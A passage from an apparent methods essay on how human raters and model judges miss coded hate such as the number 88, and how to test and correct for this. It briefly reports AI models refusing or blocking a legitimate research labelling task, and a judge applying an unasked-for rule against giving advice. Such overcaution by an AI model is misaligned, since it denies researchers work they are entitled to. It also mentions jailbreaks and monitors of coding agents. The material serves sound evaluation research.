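Hidden test questions can cause the same problem. *Ruddit* (2021), which built a dataset of Reddit comments scored for offensiveness, checked its workers by mixing in questions the researchers had already answered, about 5% of the total. It discarded all the work of anyone who scored below 70% on them. Suppose a project has 20 such questions, and staff who don't know the codes have marked three coded outputs as harmless. A rater who knows the codes and answers every question correctly would score 85%, while a rater who doesn't know them could score 100%. The informed rater would pass a 70% cutoff but fail a 90% one.

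*D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensiveness across cultures, used a stricter rule. Each participant saw 40 items, including five "undeniably non-offensive" controls, and was removed for failing any of the five. This is a reasonable way to catch inattentive people if the controls really are inoffensive, but if one contained an overlooked code, the rule would remove the participants who recognised it. Participants could also answer "I do not understand this message", which helps with unfamiliar slang but not with a code that looks like an ordinary number, such as 88.

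### Keeping the minority's flags and reasons

A project can avoid much of this by storing every rater's label, not just the combined one, and reviewing any output that even one rater flags. The review is much faster if raters give a short written reason for each flag. "Harmful" from one rater out of five could be a mistake, but anyone can check "88 is neo-Nazi code for Heil Hitler" in a reference work within a minute. The 94 false alarms in the earlier example would mostly come with weak reasons or none, and only the flags still in doubt would need to go to experts.

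Written reasons also reveal problems that the labels can't record. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments from 637 people who had rated AI-generated images for safety. Many raters had judged the user's request separately from the image, though their instructions were to concentrate on the image. "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is," one wrote. Grading the hiking note requires this kind of comment, because much of the evidence against it is in the user's request.

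The comments were optional, however, and raters left one on only 16.8% of the items they rated. A third of the raters never commented. If informed raters commented no more often, a project would lose about five out of six of their explanations, so it should require a reason with every flag.

### Modelling raters and choosing a jury

Asking informed raters about every output is expensive, so several groups have trained models to predict how particular raters would rate an output. Two of these projects used the same dataset of 107,620 social media comments, with five ratings per comment and background information about each rater.

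In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to predict whether the people a text targets would find it offensive, even if they are a small part of the rater pool. One part of their system predicts how a person with a given background and online habits would rate the text from 0 to 4, and another predicts which group the text targets. The system then predicts ratings for members of that group. Its average error for the group's mean rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that did not use information about the raters.

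The part of the system that guesses the target is likely to make mistakes on coded text. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, it named exactly the right groups 58% of the time, and at least some of them 81% of the time. The groups it missed were most often racial. A note that ends in 88 doesn't mention Jews, so a system that doesn't know the code has no basis for predicting Jewish raters' views in particular. Belonging to the targeted group is also only a rough guide to who knows the code, because many Jewish raters will never have seen it. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to decide where to collect more ratings, and warn against using them to replace a diverse pool of raters.

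*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person running the system choose which kinds of raters to represent. That person describes the jury, for example as six women and six men. The system draws many juries of real raters who fit the description, predicts how each juror would rate a new comment, and reports the verdict of the median jury. Its predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. When online moderators designed their own juries, the verdicts differed from the standard model's on 14% of comments.

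A project could record which raters passed its knowledge test and reserve jury seats for them. But the training data would be thin, because most raters in this collection rated only about 20 comments. If 1% of comments contained a code, a rater who rated 20 would have seen 0.2 coded comments on average, and the model would have almost no data for learning how informed raters react. Gordon and colleagues also note that drawing many juries protects against errors about a few jurors, but less well against errors that affect most of them.

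Another approach, which needs fewer resources, groups raters by how often they agree and trains on the groups. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which shares its main title with Ai and colleagues' paper, reports that this predicted labels better than majority voting or a separate model for each rater. The grouping needs no personal information, and it might place raters who know the same code together. But informed and uninformed raters agreed on 92 of the 100 outputs in the kappa example, so the groups could easily reflect disagreements about ordinary offensiveness rather than knowledge of the code.

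### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec and colleagues' solution needs no background data and works on a single question. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. On average, people therefore predict a higher share of "yes" votes than there actually is, so the method picks "no".

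Now let 100 raters grade the hiking note. Twenty know the code, vote "harmful" and realise that only about 20% of raters will do the same. The other 80 see a friendly note and expect 2% to call it harmful. The average prediction is

0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 2% = 5.6%

The actual vote for "harmful" is 20%, well above 5.6%, so "harmful" wins although four fifths of the raters voted against it.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, the one study that used paid online workers. Those workers' predictions mostly fell between 40% and 60%, which made it hard for the rule to overturn a majority. The rule would fail on the hiking note if the 80 uninformed raters all predicted 50%, because the average prediction would then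 be 44% and "harmless" would win.

A bigger problem is that a mistaken minority can win in the same way. Suppose the note comes from one radio operator to another, so the 88 is innocent. Twenty suspicious raters call it harmful and expect 20% to agree. The other 80 see nothing odd and expect 2%. The average prediction is again 5.6%, so "harmful" wins, this time wrongly. The rule uses only votes and predictions, which are identical for the two notes. It would get the radio message right only if the majority expected the over-reading. If the 80 expected a quarter of raters to be suspicious of any 88, the average prediction would be 24% and "harmless" would win.

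On a panel of five, the rule can amount to flagging on a single vote. One flag is 20% of the vote. If the other four raters expect 2% of raters to flag the output, the rule flags it unless the rater who flagged it predicts that more than 92% will agree. The panel would then have nearly the same 9.6% false alarm rate as before.

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule finds the best answer for ideal respondents, but they assume that these respondents all know the possible situations and how people would vote in each. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) notes a similar assumption of shared starting beliefs in Bayesian truth serum, an earlier method of Prelec's. A rater who has never heard of the code can't consider how people would vote if the note were coded. The proof therefore doesn't cover groups in which some raters don't know the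 code, even when the rule happens to give the right answer.

There seems to be no published test of the rule on hate speech or safety labels. The closest evidence, on how well raters predict each other, is discouraging. Weerasooriya and colleagues found that American Democrats, Republicans and independents were poor at predicting whether political comments would offend people in the other two camps. In Wang and colleagues' study, every ethnic group and both men and women thought that others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves. If raters also overestimated how many people would flag a coded output, the average prediction would rise and the rule would select "harmful" less often.

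Ai and colleagues studied a version of the rule for AI models. It infers the predictions from how the models' answers correlate across many questions, and in their setting it did no better than majority voting. They suggest that capable models have less of the shared bias that the rule exploits. But not knowing a code is a bias of this kind, so the result may not carry over to coded harm.

A project could run the missing test with the paired items from its knowledge test, such as the hiking note and the radio message. It would only need to ask each rater to also predict how many others will flag the item, then check whether the rule distinguishes the two items in each pair.

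## Testing whether a model judge knows the codes and uses what it knows

Even a large panel of raters may include nobody who knows what 88 means to neo-Nazis. A model judge's training data very probably included an explanation, because companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text. The judge may still pass the hiking note, and a tester can't tell from the grade whether it lacked the fact or failed to use it. The tester has to check separately which codes the judge can explain and what it flags when nobody has mentioned codes.

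### How the question changes the answer

In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, on the hidden meanings in their glossary. They asked about 480 expressions, including variants, and used twelve prompts for each. Some prompts began with a definition of a dog whistle, and some included the word "secretly", to hint that the expression had a hidden meaning. The first author read all 5,760 answers and checked whether each one gave that meaning:

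| Prompt | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---:|---:|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

The model was the same throughout, so the 8.5% measures how often GPT-3 gave a hidden meaning without being asked for one and is weak evidence of how many it had learned. GPT-3 gave at least one correct answer for 80.3% of the dog whistles, so a tester who asks once and gets the dictionary definition can't conclude that the model doesn't know the code.

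The 80.3% is probably too high, though, because twelve prompts give a model twelve chances, and a prompt that hints at a secret meaning encourages guessing. A tester can check for guessing by adding expressions that have no hidden meaning and counting how often the model makes one up.

GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 56.0% of answers about formal dog whistles, the kind politicians use, but in only 29.4% of answers about online ones. When the researchers asked it to list dog whistles itself, it produced 69.4% of the formal ones in the glossary and 12.9% of the online ones. It did worst on transphobic codes. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that many of these codes are recent, and that people often put them in screen names and profiles, which may be rarer in training data than posts.

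They also suspect that GPT-3 may have memorised articles that expose particular dog whistles. If so, a model judge will tend to know the codes that journalists and researchers have written about, which are also the easiest for a tester to find. A test built from public reference works will then overestimate what the judge knows about newer or more obscure codes.

### A classifier that cannot explain itself

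The same researchers tested Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, without giving it any information about codes. They filled the gap in each of 237 templates for hateful sentences with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle, producing 7,665 sentences. On average, the service scored the sentences as less toxic when they contained a dog whistle, whether the target was Black people, Jews or transgender people.

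Some slurs, especially antisemitic ones, also scored lower than the ordinary names of the groups they target. Mendelsohn and colleagues think the service may not have recognised that these words refer to groups. If so, a classifier can miss even explicit harm because it lacks the vocabulary.

A tester can't ask Perspective what a word means, so its low scores could reflect either a knowledge gap or an application gap. They could also reflect what the score measures, which is how likely a reader is to find the text toxic. If most readers would miss the code, a low score may be accurate, and the mistake is using it to measure coded harm.

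According to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, from Jigsaw, the part of Google that runs Perspective, the service will stay active until December 31, 2026 and then close, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Projects that have tracked toxicity with Perspective will then need to start again with another grader, because they won't be able to rescore old outputs or score new ones on the same scale.

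GPT-3 and Perspective are different systems, so the two experiments don't directly compare knowledge of the codes with use of that knowledge. But the GPT-3 results do show that a model can have learned a fact and not produce it until the prompt hints at it, which safety evaluations normally don't do.

### Correct flags for the wrong reason

Kruk and colleagues tested models on codes in 100 sentences. Fifty contained a dog whistle, 25 used a dog whistle term innocently, and 25 contained no such term. The models received a definition of a dog whistle and had to say whether each sentence contained one and, if so, name and define it. For comparison, 62 crowd workers did the same task, but chose the names and definitions from a list of options.

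The researchers published accuracy and F1 scores, from which one can work out roughly how many of the 50 coded sentences each grader got right:

| Grader | Noticed a dog whistle | Named the right one | Defined it correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crowd workers | 31 | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 19 | 13 |
| GPT-4, with examples in the prompt | 46 | 31 | 27 |
| Gemini, with examples in the prompt | 50 | 39 | 37 |

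Without examples, GPT-4 noticed 45 of the 50 dog whistles but could define only 13. It also flagged about 10 of the 50 sentences that contained no dog whistle. Kruk and colleagues found that models often flagged provocative language that was not coded. In a safety evaluation, such a flag looks the same as one from a judge that understands the code. But a judge that reacts to an angry tone will catch a code in a rant and miss it in a friendly note about a walk.

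The researchers then made the task easier. They gave the models an expression, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing the expression, and asked which sentences used the coded meaning. They repeated each question and kept only the answers that stayed the same. With this method, 96.2% of the sentences that GPT-4 labeled as coded were coded, though it missed more of the coded ones.

That tradeoff made sense for Kruk and colleagues, who wanted a dataset of clear examples. But in a safety evaluation, discarding every case where the judge is uncertain could remove much of the coded harm.

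The method did less well on the 16,550 examples that the researchers collected with it. They checked 400 by hand and found that 85.3% were right. Some errors were dog whistles whose meaning differed from the glossary's, such as "terrorists" for liberals instead of Muslims. Counting these as correct raised the figure to 89.4%. Most of the remaining errors came from people who used the coded meaning without attacking anyone. One was a congresswoman who warned that people in the Muslim world worried the American campaign against terrorism might become a war on Islam. A judge that has the decoded meaning can still fail to distinguish people who use a code from people who object to it.

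Some models didn't answer. Gemini's service blocked responses about sentences with words such as "groomers", even after the researchers had set its harassment and harm filters to their least restrictive settings. The open model Mixtral sometimes responded that it could not do the task. A project should record these cases separately, because software that treats a missing grade as a pass will count every refusal as a miss.

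### How far newer models have moved on

Mehta and Giunchiglia tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, as well as people, on their 100 expressions used by children. The models explained the basic meaning of 58% to 68% of the expressions. They scored between 32.5% and 42.3% on potential harm, close to the professional moderators' 38% and far below the young people's 92%. Claude had the highest score on all three measures.

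The models did badly even though they were prompted to analyse each expression for potential concerns. That makes a knowledge gap more likely than an application gap, at least for much of this slang. But the researchers scored the models, like the adults, against young people's interpretations, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

All of these models are now old. Firoozfar and colleagues tested three more recent ones on their 2,000 posts, and all three did best when the prompt included the researchers' own description of encoding mechanisms, rather than one of four older classifications or none. The gain in accuracy over the best alternative varied by judge: 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

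Models also differ in the mistakes they make. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several models on coded language in Chinese customer reviews, with a definition and examples in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but also raised more false alarms. A small Qwen model's flags were most often correct, and DeepSeek V3.2 had the best balance. The right judge for a project may therefore depend on whether it is more important to avoid missed harm or false alarms.

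GPT-3's 8.5% is out of date. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than GPT-5.4, and very likely all of them can explain 88. But the newer results don't show that judges use such knowledge unprompted. Firoozfar and colleagues asked the models to detect coded language, and even then all three did better with a description of how codes work. Children's slang is a different problem because new expressions keep appearing after a model's training data ends, so a new model may be able to explain every expression on Mehta and Giunchiglia's list but not this year's slang.

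### Do smaller judges lack the associations?

Projects often use a small model as the judge because it can grade thousands of outputs cheaply. One recent experiment seems to suggest that small models lack the knowledge to recognise number codes.

In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) asked three Claude models to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. The request usually followed five unrelated examples in which someone asks for a number and gets one. In one version, all five numbers were extremist codes, including 88. Other versions used random numbers, lucky numbers or nonsense words, and one had no examples. Abram ran each version 100 times and counted the "dark" guests, a category that included Nazis but also Dracula and Napoleon.

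Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, chose much the same mix of guests every time. Sonnet 4.6 chose darker guests after the extremist numbers, and in a few runs it invited only leading Nazis. Opus 4.6, the most capable, also chose darker guests, but the effect was two to four times smaller. Abram concludes that Haiku was unaffected because it lacks the rich cultural associations of the larger models.

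The experiment doesn't establish this. Abram never ran the obvious check of asking Haiku what the numbers mean. Haiku's choices also stayed the same after nonsense words, and unfamiliarity with cultural associations can't explain that, since nonsense words have none. Sonnet, by contrast, reacted to every kind of example. After nonsense words, it abandoned the dinner party in about 40% of runs and wrote more nonsense, and even lucky numbers made its guests darker. Haiku may give less weight to irrelevant examples, which is one of Abram's explanations for the small effect on Opus.

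Choosing dinner guests is also very different from grading, so whether 88 sways a model's choices doesn't show how reliably the model would flag it.

One response that Abram prints is more informative about judges than the averages are. After the extremist numbers, the model listed 20 guests, nearly all Nazis or fascists. It then refused to continue, writing that it had noticed hate symbols among the numbers. The model had the relevant knowledge but used it only after answering. A judge that gives its grade before its reasons could make the same mistake, so it seems wise to have judges write down any second meanings before they grade.

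Small judges can also be less reliable for reasons unrelated to codes. In *PRBench* (2025), three models and pairs of experts checked AI responses to professional tasks against criteria that experts had written. The two experts agreed at a kappa of 0.59. GPT-4.1 and the smaller o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well, with kappas of about 0.60, but Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.54. The criteria already specified what to look for, so at least part of Haiku's shortfall may come from how it applies instructions. Since o4-mini did as well as GPT-4.1, small judges don't all seem to have this weakness.

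### Grading beyond one's knowledge

Research on finance questions shows more clearly what happens when a judge lacks a fact. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 questions with model answers. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, collected 1,200 responses from six AI models and had people mark each one as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the responses.

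Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. Giving the judges the experts' answers largely solved the problem. On questions GPT-4o could not answer, its agreement with the experts on which of two responses was better (kappa) fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference. A small model with an expert's answer could grade better than GPT-4o without one.

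For coded harm, the decoded meaning would serve as the reference answer. A judge that mistakes the 88 in a note for a route number is in effect grading the note against its own wrong reference answer. Judges may do worse on codes than on finance, because a judge can see that a finance question requires knowledge but may not notice that an 88 at the end of a friendly note does too.

The reference also has to be right. On a subset of the questions, the judges' kappa was 0.69 with expert answers, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with answers that people had deliberately made wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of the existing benchmark's 40 reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. If a model writes a project's decoded meanings, someone should check them.

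*FrontierFinance* (2026) reports a similar improvement on more recent tasks. When the judge received a detailed marking scheme, the correlation between its scores and the experts' rose from 0.20 to 0.63. Part of that gain may reflect a weak starting point, because someone without financial expertise had written the scoring prompt.

Telling a judge to act like an expert helps much less than giving it expert knowledge. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared a model judge with specialists in dietetics and mental health. The judge agreed with the specialists on the better response in 64% of cases in dietetics and 60% in mental health, and telling it to act as an expert raised agreement by only about 4%. The specialists agreed with each other 73% of the time. By analogy, a prompt that begins "You are an expert on extremist symbols" may help a judge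 use what it knows, but it can't supply the meaning of a code that the judge never learned.

### When judges disagree about subtle harm

Harm can be hard to see even when it isn't coded. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues had six model judges grade responses to about 350 prompts. Some prompts concerned violence, crime and similar topics. The others asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people.

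In English, Krippendorff's alpha for the judges' agreement on whether responses were safe was 0.60 for the violence group. For advice and decisions, alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, although the judges gave the same verdict, usually "safe", about 74% of the time.

Part of this disagreement seems to come from a gap in the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges, given the same instructions, mostly passed it. Individual judges were also inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed an English response that lacked a warning, then marked the Hindi translation as unsafe because it lacked one. The researchers found this judge better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting what a response had left out.

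Their subtle harms were bad advice and unfair decisions, not coded language, and they had no correct labels to measure accuracy against. When judges disagree about financial advice, a project can at least see that there is a problem. Coded harm could easily produce agreement instead, because model judges that all miss a code will give the same answer, just as human raters do.

### Testing a judge in four conditions

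Nearly all the studies of codes described above told the model to look for hidden meanings or potential harm in particular expressions, which an ordinary safety evaluation doesn't do. The published figures may therefore overstate how much coded harm a judge flags in normal use, so a project has to measure this for itself.

A simple test has the judge grade the same outputs in four conditions:

1. The judge receives only its normal instructions.
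2. It also receives a general warning that words, numbers or symbols may have a second meaning for some readers.
3. It receives the decoded meaning but no warning.
4. It receives both.

The warning shouldn't name any code in the test. The decoded meaning should be a fact and not a verdict, for example "Neo-Nazis use 88 to mean 'Heil Hitler', and radio operators use it to mean 'hugs and kisses'."

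The table shows invented results for 100 outputs that contain coded harm. Each column is a judge with only one kind of gap:

| Outputs flagged | Knowledge gap | Application gap | Rule gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal instructions | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Warning only | 18 | 81 | 15 |
| Decoded meaning only | 84 | 85 | 17 |
| Both | 88 | 88 | 19 |

A judge with a knowledge gap needs the decoded meaning, but a warning is enough for a judge with an application gap. Neither helps much with a rule gap.

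The project can confirm a rule gap by adding a fifth run with instructions to count implicit harm. If the judge still passes the outputs, it may be treating the second meaning as harmless or as unintended by the writer. The answer key may also be wrong.

A judge with a knowledge gap and a judge with an application gap both go from 12 flags in the first condition to 88 in the last, so only the condition with the warning alone distinguishes them.

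A real judge will miss outputs for different reasons, so the project should look at each output as well as the totals. Suppose a judge flags 12 outputs under its normal instructions, another 30 once it has a warning, and another 35 only when it has the decoded meaning. It never flags the remaining 23. Adding a one-sentence warning to the prompt would then fix up to 30 of the 88 misses. Fixing another 35 would require a source of decoded meanings, and the last 23 suggest a problem with the rules.

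Some of those 35 may not be true knowledge gaps, because the warning may have been too weak. With GPT-3, the word "secretly" helped much less than a definition. Kruk and colleagues also found that performance varied widely with the wording of the prompt. Before deciding that a judge doesn't know a code, the tester should ask it what the expression means, in a separate session and in several ways. If the judge can explain it, the miss was an application gap that the warning failed to fix.

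### Keeping the comparison fair

Each coded output needs an innocent partner, as in the test for human raters. Suppose a warning raises flags on the hiking notes and other coded outputs from 20 to 60 out of 100, but also raises flags on their innocent partners from 5 to 45. The gap was 15 before the warning and is still 15, so the judge now flags more outputs of both kinds but is no better at telling them apart.

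Extra text can also change a judge's behaviour whatever its meaning, as nonsense words did with Sonnet in Abram's experiment. A useful control is to add a factual note of similar length about something irrelevant. If the note raises the number of flags as much as adding the decoded meaning does, the meaning itself wasn't responsible for the increase.

Model judges are easier to test than people in one respect, because the same judge can grade every output in all four conditions. A human rater can't unlearn what 88 means, but a model judge starts afresh in each new session as long as the system doesn't carry over memory. Testers should use a new session for each grade so that a code in one output can't affect the grade of the next.

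Because the same outputs appear in each condition, the tester can count changes of verdict. For example, a warning might turn 30 passes into flags and 5 flags into passes. If the warning had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 45,000 times. A split of 6 to 3 would be very weak evidence of an effect. Judges can also change their answers from one run to the next. Krumdick and colleagues handled this with a majority vote over five runs, but a tester should keep the individual results too, because a judge that flags a note in two runs out of five will often miss it in practice.

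People who know the codes need to help build the answer key. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of whether language models can decode extremist slang, describes a method in which a program picks out likely in-group words from social patterns and changes over time in online conversations. Experts then review each word with examples of its use and decide whether it belongs to the group's language.

The project should report results separately for each type of code, as with human raters. For a model judge, it should also separate codes that came into use before the judge's training data ends from those that came into use later. A judge that does well on number codes from the 1990s may do badly on last summer's slang. The project should repeat the test whenever it changes the judge or edits the grading prompt, since even a new model from the same company may respond differently to the same warning.

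## Estimating the coded harm that a safety evaluation misses

If graders miss most coded harm, the harm rate measured in a safety evaluation is probably too low. A team that has tested its graders can estimate how much too low the rate is, and can check the estimate by asking experts to review outputs the graders passed.

### A benchmark built from dog whistles

In *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke coded harm. They wrote 50 prompt templates, each with a blank for a term, including a request for a speech supporting the term and a request for a joke about it. They filled the blanks with dog whistles from the glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues and named the resulting 11,150 prompts DOGBENCH. For comparison, they filled the same blanks with openly offensive words to make 5,900 explicit prompts.

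They tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the responses and, on average, marked 16.70% of those to dog whistle prompts as harmful, compared with 3.83% of those to explicit prompts. All ten models did worse on the dog whistles, with rates ranging from 11.76% for Phi-4 to 24.59% for Mixtral-8x7B.

Larger models were no safer on dog whistle prompts. Llama 3.1 had a harm rate of 16.78% at 8 billion parameters and 19.75% at 70 billion, while Qwen2.5 had 15.09% at 32 billion and 15.99% at 72 billion. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at inferring the hidden meaning and so more likely to write text that fits it. That is possible, but the evidence is two pairs of models, and chance could easily explain the Qwen difference.

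The kind of prompt mattered more:

| Kind of prompt | Harmful, dog whistle prompts | Harmful, explicit prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Role play | 17.80% | 2.37% |
| Opinion | 11.75% | 0.90% |
| Humour | 21.54% | 9.62% |
| Story | 14.72% | 1.95% |

Humour produced the most harm in both columns. The researchers think that models mistake harmful jokes for acceptable creative writing. Dog whistles roughly doubled the rate of harm for humour, the smallest proportional increase, and multiplied it by 13 for opinions. Joke prompts therefore seem to weaken a model's caution in general, not just about codes.

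### How much of the fourfold gap survives

For each response to a dog whistle prompt, the judge received the term, its decoded meaning, and a prompt that described the judge as a specialist in coded language. Graders rarely get this help, so the 16.70% estimates what an informed grader would find, not how much an ordinary evaluation would miss. Measuring that would require grading the same responses again without the decoded meanings, as in the four-condition test of model judges.

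The judge also used different rubrics for the two sets of prompts. For dog whistle prompts, it could mark a response as implicitly harmful if the response defended attitudes or policies that signal exclusion to a reader who knows the hidden meaning. The rubric for explicit prompts had no such category. Its instructions were to look for explicit harm, which included text that "normalizes" or "justifies" discrimination as well as insults.

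Whether implicit harm counts makes a big difference. On dog whistle prompts, the smaller Llama model refused 24.01% of the time, and the judge marked 59.21% of responses as harmless, 16.45% as implicitly harmful and 0.33% as explicitly harmful. The same model's harm rate on explicit prompts was 5.80%. If only explicit harm counted for dog whistles, explicit prompts would appear about 18 times as dangerous. That comparison isn't fair either, because the harmful category for explicit prompts is broader than the explicit category for dog whistles.

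The list of coded terms includes some with ordinary meanings, such as "cut taxes", "public school", "property rights" and "Google". A model asked for an editorial supporting "cut taxes" may write an ordinary argument about household budgets. A judge that has just read the hidden meaning could mark this as implicit harm, although most people who argue for lower taxes don't intend a coded meaning. The offensive words in the other set rarely allow such an innocent reading.

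The templates' labels for and against a term have a similar problem. Prompts that favoured the term had an average harm rate of 21.25%, compared with 13.50% for prompts that opposed it. But the list also includes "food stamps" and "affirmative action", and an editorial against food stamps may be closer to the coded message than one in favour.

The results may also come from fewer terms than the benchmark contains. The benchmark has 11,150 prompts and 50 templates, which implies 223 terms. Only one opinion template is neutral, and it asks the model to explain the term's implicit meaning. If a model had answered it for all 223 terms, its harm rate would be a multiple of about 0.45%. The ten published rates are all 0%, 2.78% or 5.56%, which match 0, 1 or 2 harmful responses out of 36. Other rates in the paper also fit 36 terms. Liu and colleagues don't mention using a subset. If they used only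 36 terms, each model answered about 1,800 dog whistle prompts, and the average could depend heavily on which terms they chose.

I would not use the fourfold figure to measure how much more harm dog whistles cause. The study still shows that all ten models often wrote supportive or playful text around coded terms, and that an informed judge objected to about one response in six. The researchers also repeated the test on the smaller Llama model with less randomness in its responses, and the gap remained, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. However, the same judge and rubrics produced both sets of scores.

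### What 92.6% agreement leaves open

To check the judge, the researchers had people verify a random sample of 500 responses. The human judgements matched the judge's scores in 92.6% of cases, leaving 37 disagreements.

Suppose the sample mirrors the overall rate, so that the judge flagged about 83 of the 500 responses. If every disagreement was a harmful response that the judge passed, there were 120 harmful responses and the judge's sensitivity was 83/120, or about 69%. If every disagreement was a false alarm, only 46 responses were harmful and the judge caught all of them. The true harm rate in the sample could be from about 9% to 24%. A count of misses and false alarms among the 37 disagreements would have narrowed this range.

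The calculation also assumes that the human annotators were right. Liu and colleagues don't describe the annotators' expertise or say whether they saw the decoded meanings. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge because it agreed with the annotators more often than GPT-5, which agreed 88.4% of the time. If the annotators didn't know the codes, choosing a judge this way would favour one that missed the same coded harm.

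Even a well-validated judge can fail on a new kind of output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested model judges on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Using 6,642 human-verified labels, it found that judges often performed close to chance when the attacks and the attacked models changed the style of the outputs. Coded language is a different kind of change, but a judge's sensitivity to slurs is a similarly poor guide to its sensitivity to codes. *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection* reports that general hate speech detection does worse on specific kinds of hatred, and that knowing the coded terms can improve detection significantly.

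### Correcting the reported rate

Suppose a project grades 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are harmful. The true harm rate is 5%, but the project doesn't know this. Its graders have the following invented results:

| Kind of output | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit harm | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Coded harm | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Harmless | 9,500 | 95 | 1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 345 | 3.45% |

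The evaluation's reported harm rate is 3.45%. This is closer to the true rate than the graders' accuracy would suggest, because their 95 false alarms partly offset the 250 harmful outputs they missed.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in 1978, for screening tests in medicine. It starts from the two sources of flags:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

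Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The project now needs a figure for sensitivity. If it has tested its graders only on slurs and threats, it will use 95%:

(0.0345 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0245 / 0.94 = 2.6%

The correction has made the estimate worse. The formula removes the false alarms but adds back almost nothing for missed harm, because it assumes that the graders miss only one harmful output in 20. Their true sensitivity is 250/500, or 50%, and with this figure the formula gives the right answer:

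0.0245 / (0.50 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0245 / 0.49 = 5%

The graders' overall sensitivity of 50% depends on the mix of explicit and coded harm, which is part of what the project is trying to find out. To avoid relying on that figure, the project can have experts sort the 345 flagged outputs. The experts find 190 with explicit harm, 60 with coded harm and 95 false alarms. If separate tests have shown that the graders catch 95% of explicit harm and 20% of coded harm, the project can divide the two harm counts by the matching sensitivities. That gives 190/0.95 = 200 outputs with explicit harm and 60/0.20 = 300 with coded harm.

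Errors in specificity also matter a lot because harmless outputs are common. If the true specificity is 99% but the project uses 98%, the formula gives about 3% instead of 5%, even with the right sensitivity. If the project uses 96%, the estimate is negative, which makes the mistake obvious.

Using the same graders to compare two models doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a second model also produces 500 harmful outputs in 10,000, but 100 are explicit and 400 are coded. The graders flag 95 explicit outputs, 80 coded ones and 95 harmless ones, for a reported rate of 2.7%. That is about a fifth lower than the first model's rate, so the second model appears safer even though it produces the same number of harmful outputs.

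### Planting test items

A project can measure how much coded harm its graders catch by mixing outputs with known coded harm into their ordinary work. This resembles the first stage of the knowledge test for raters, but it can continue throughout the evaluation. The project has to remove the added outputs before it calculates the harm rate.

Real outputs that experts have identified make the best test items, because invented ones may be unrealistically easy or hard. Each should be paired with an innocent output, as in the knowledge test. The project should also plant items in every language it evaluates. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 247 people judge the harm of stereotypes that language models produced. Most of the harmful stereotypes were specific to a language or shared within a cultural region, and the models had systematic blind spots when judging harm themselves.

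A small number of planted items gives only a rough correction. If graders catch 10 out of 50, their sensitivity is probably between 11% and 33%, so the true total behind the 60 coded outputs in the example could be from about 180 to 540. If they catch 40 out of 200, the range narrows to about 230 to 400. Both ranges assume that the planted items are as hard to spot as the real ones.

The closest published example is OpenAI's test of a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by the company's coding agents, reported in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The monitor gave a serious rating 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as serious, but only 69% of the time on 63 borderline transcripts. A project that plants only blatant codes would similarly overestimate how much coded harm its graders catch.

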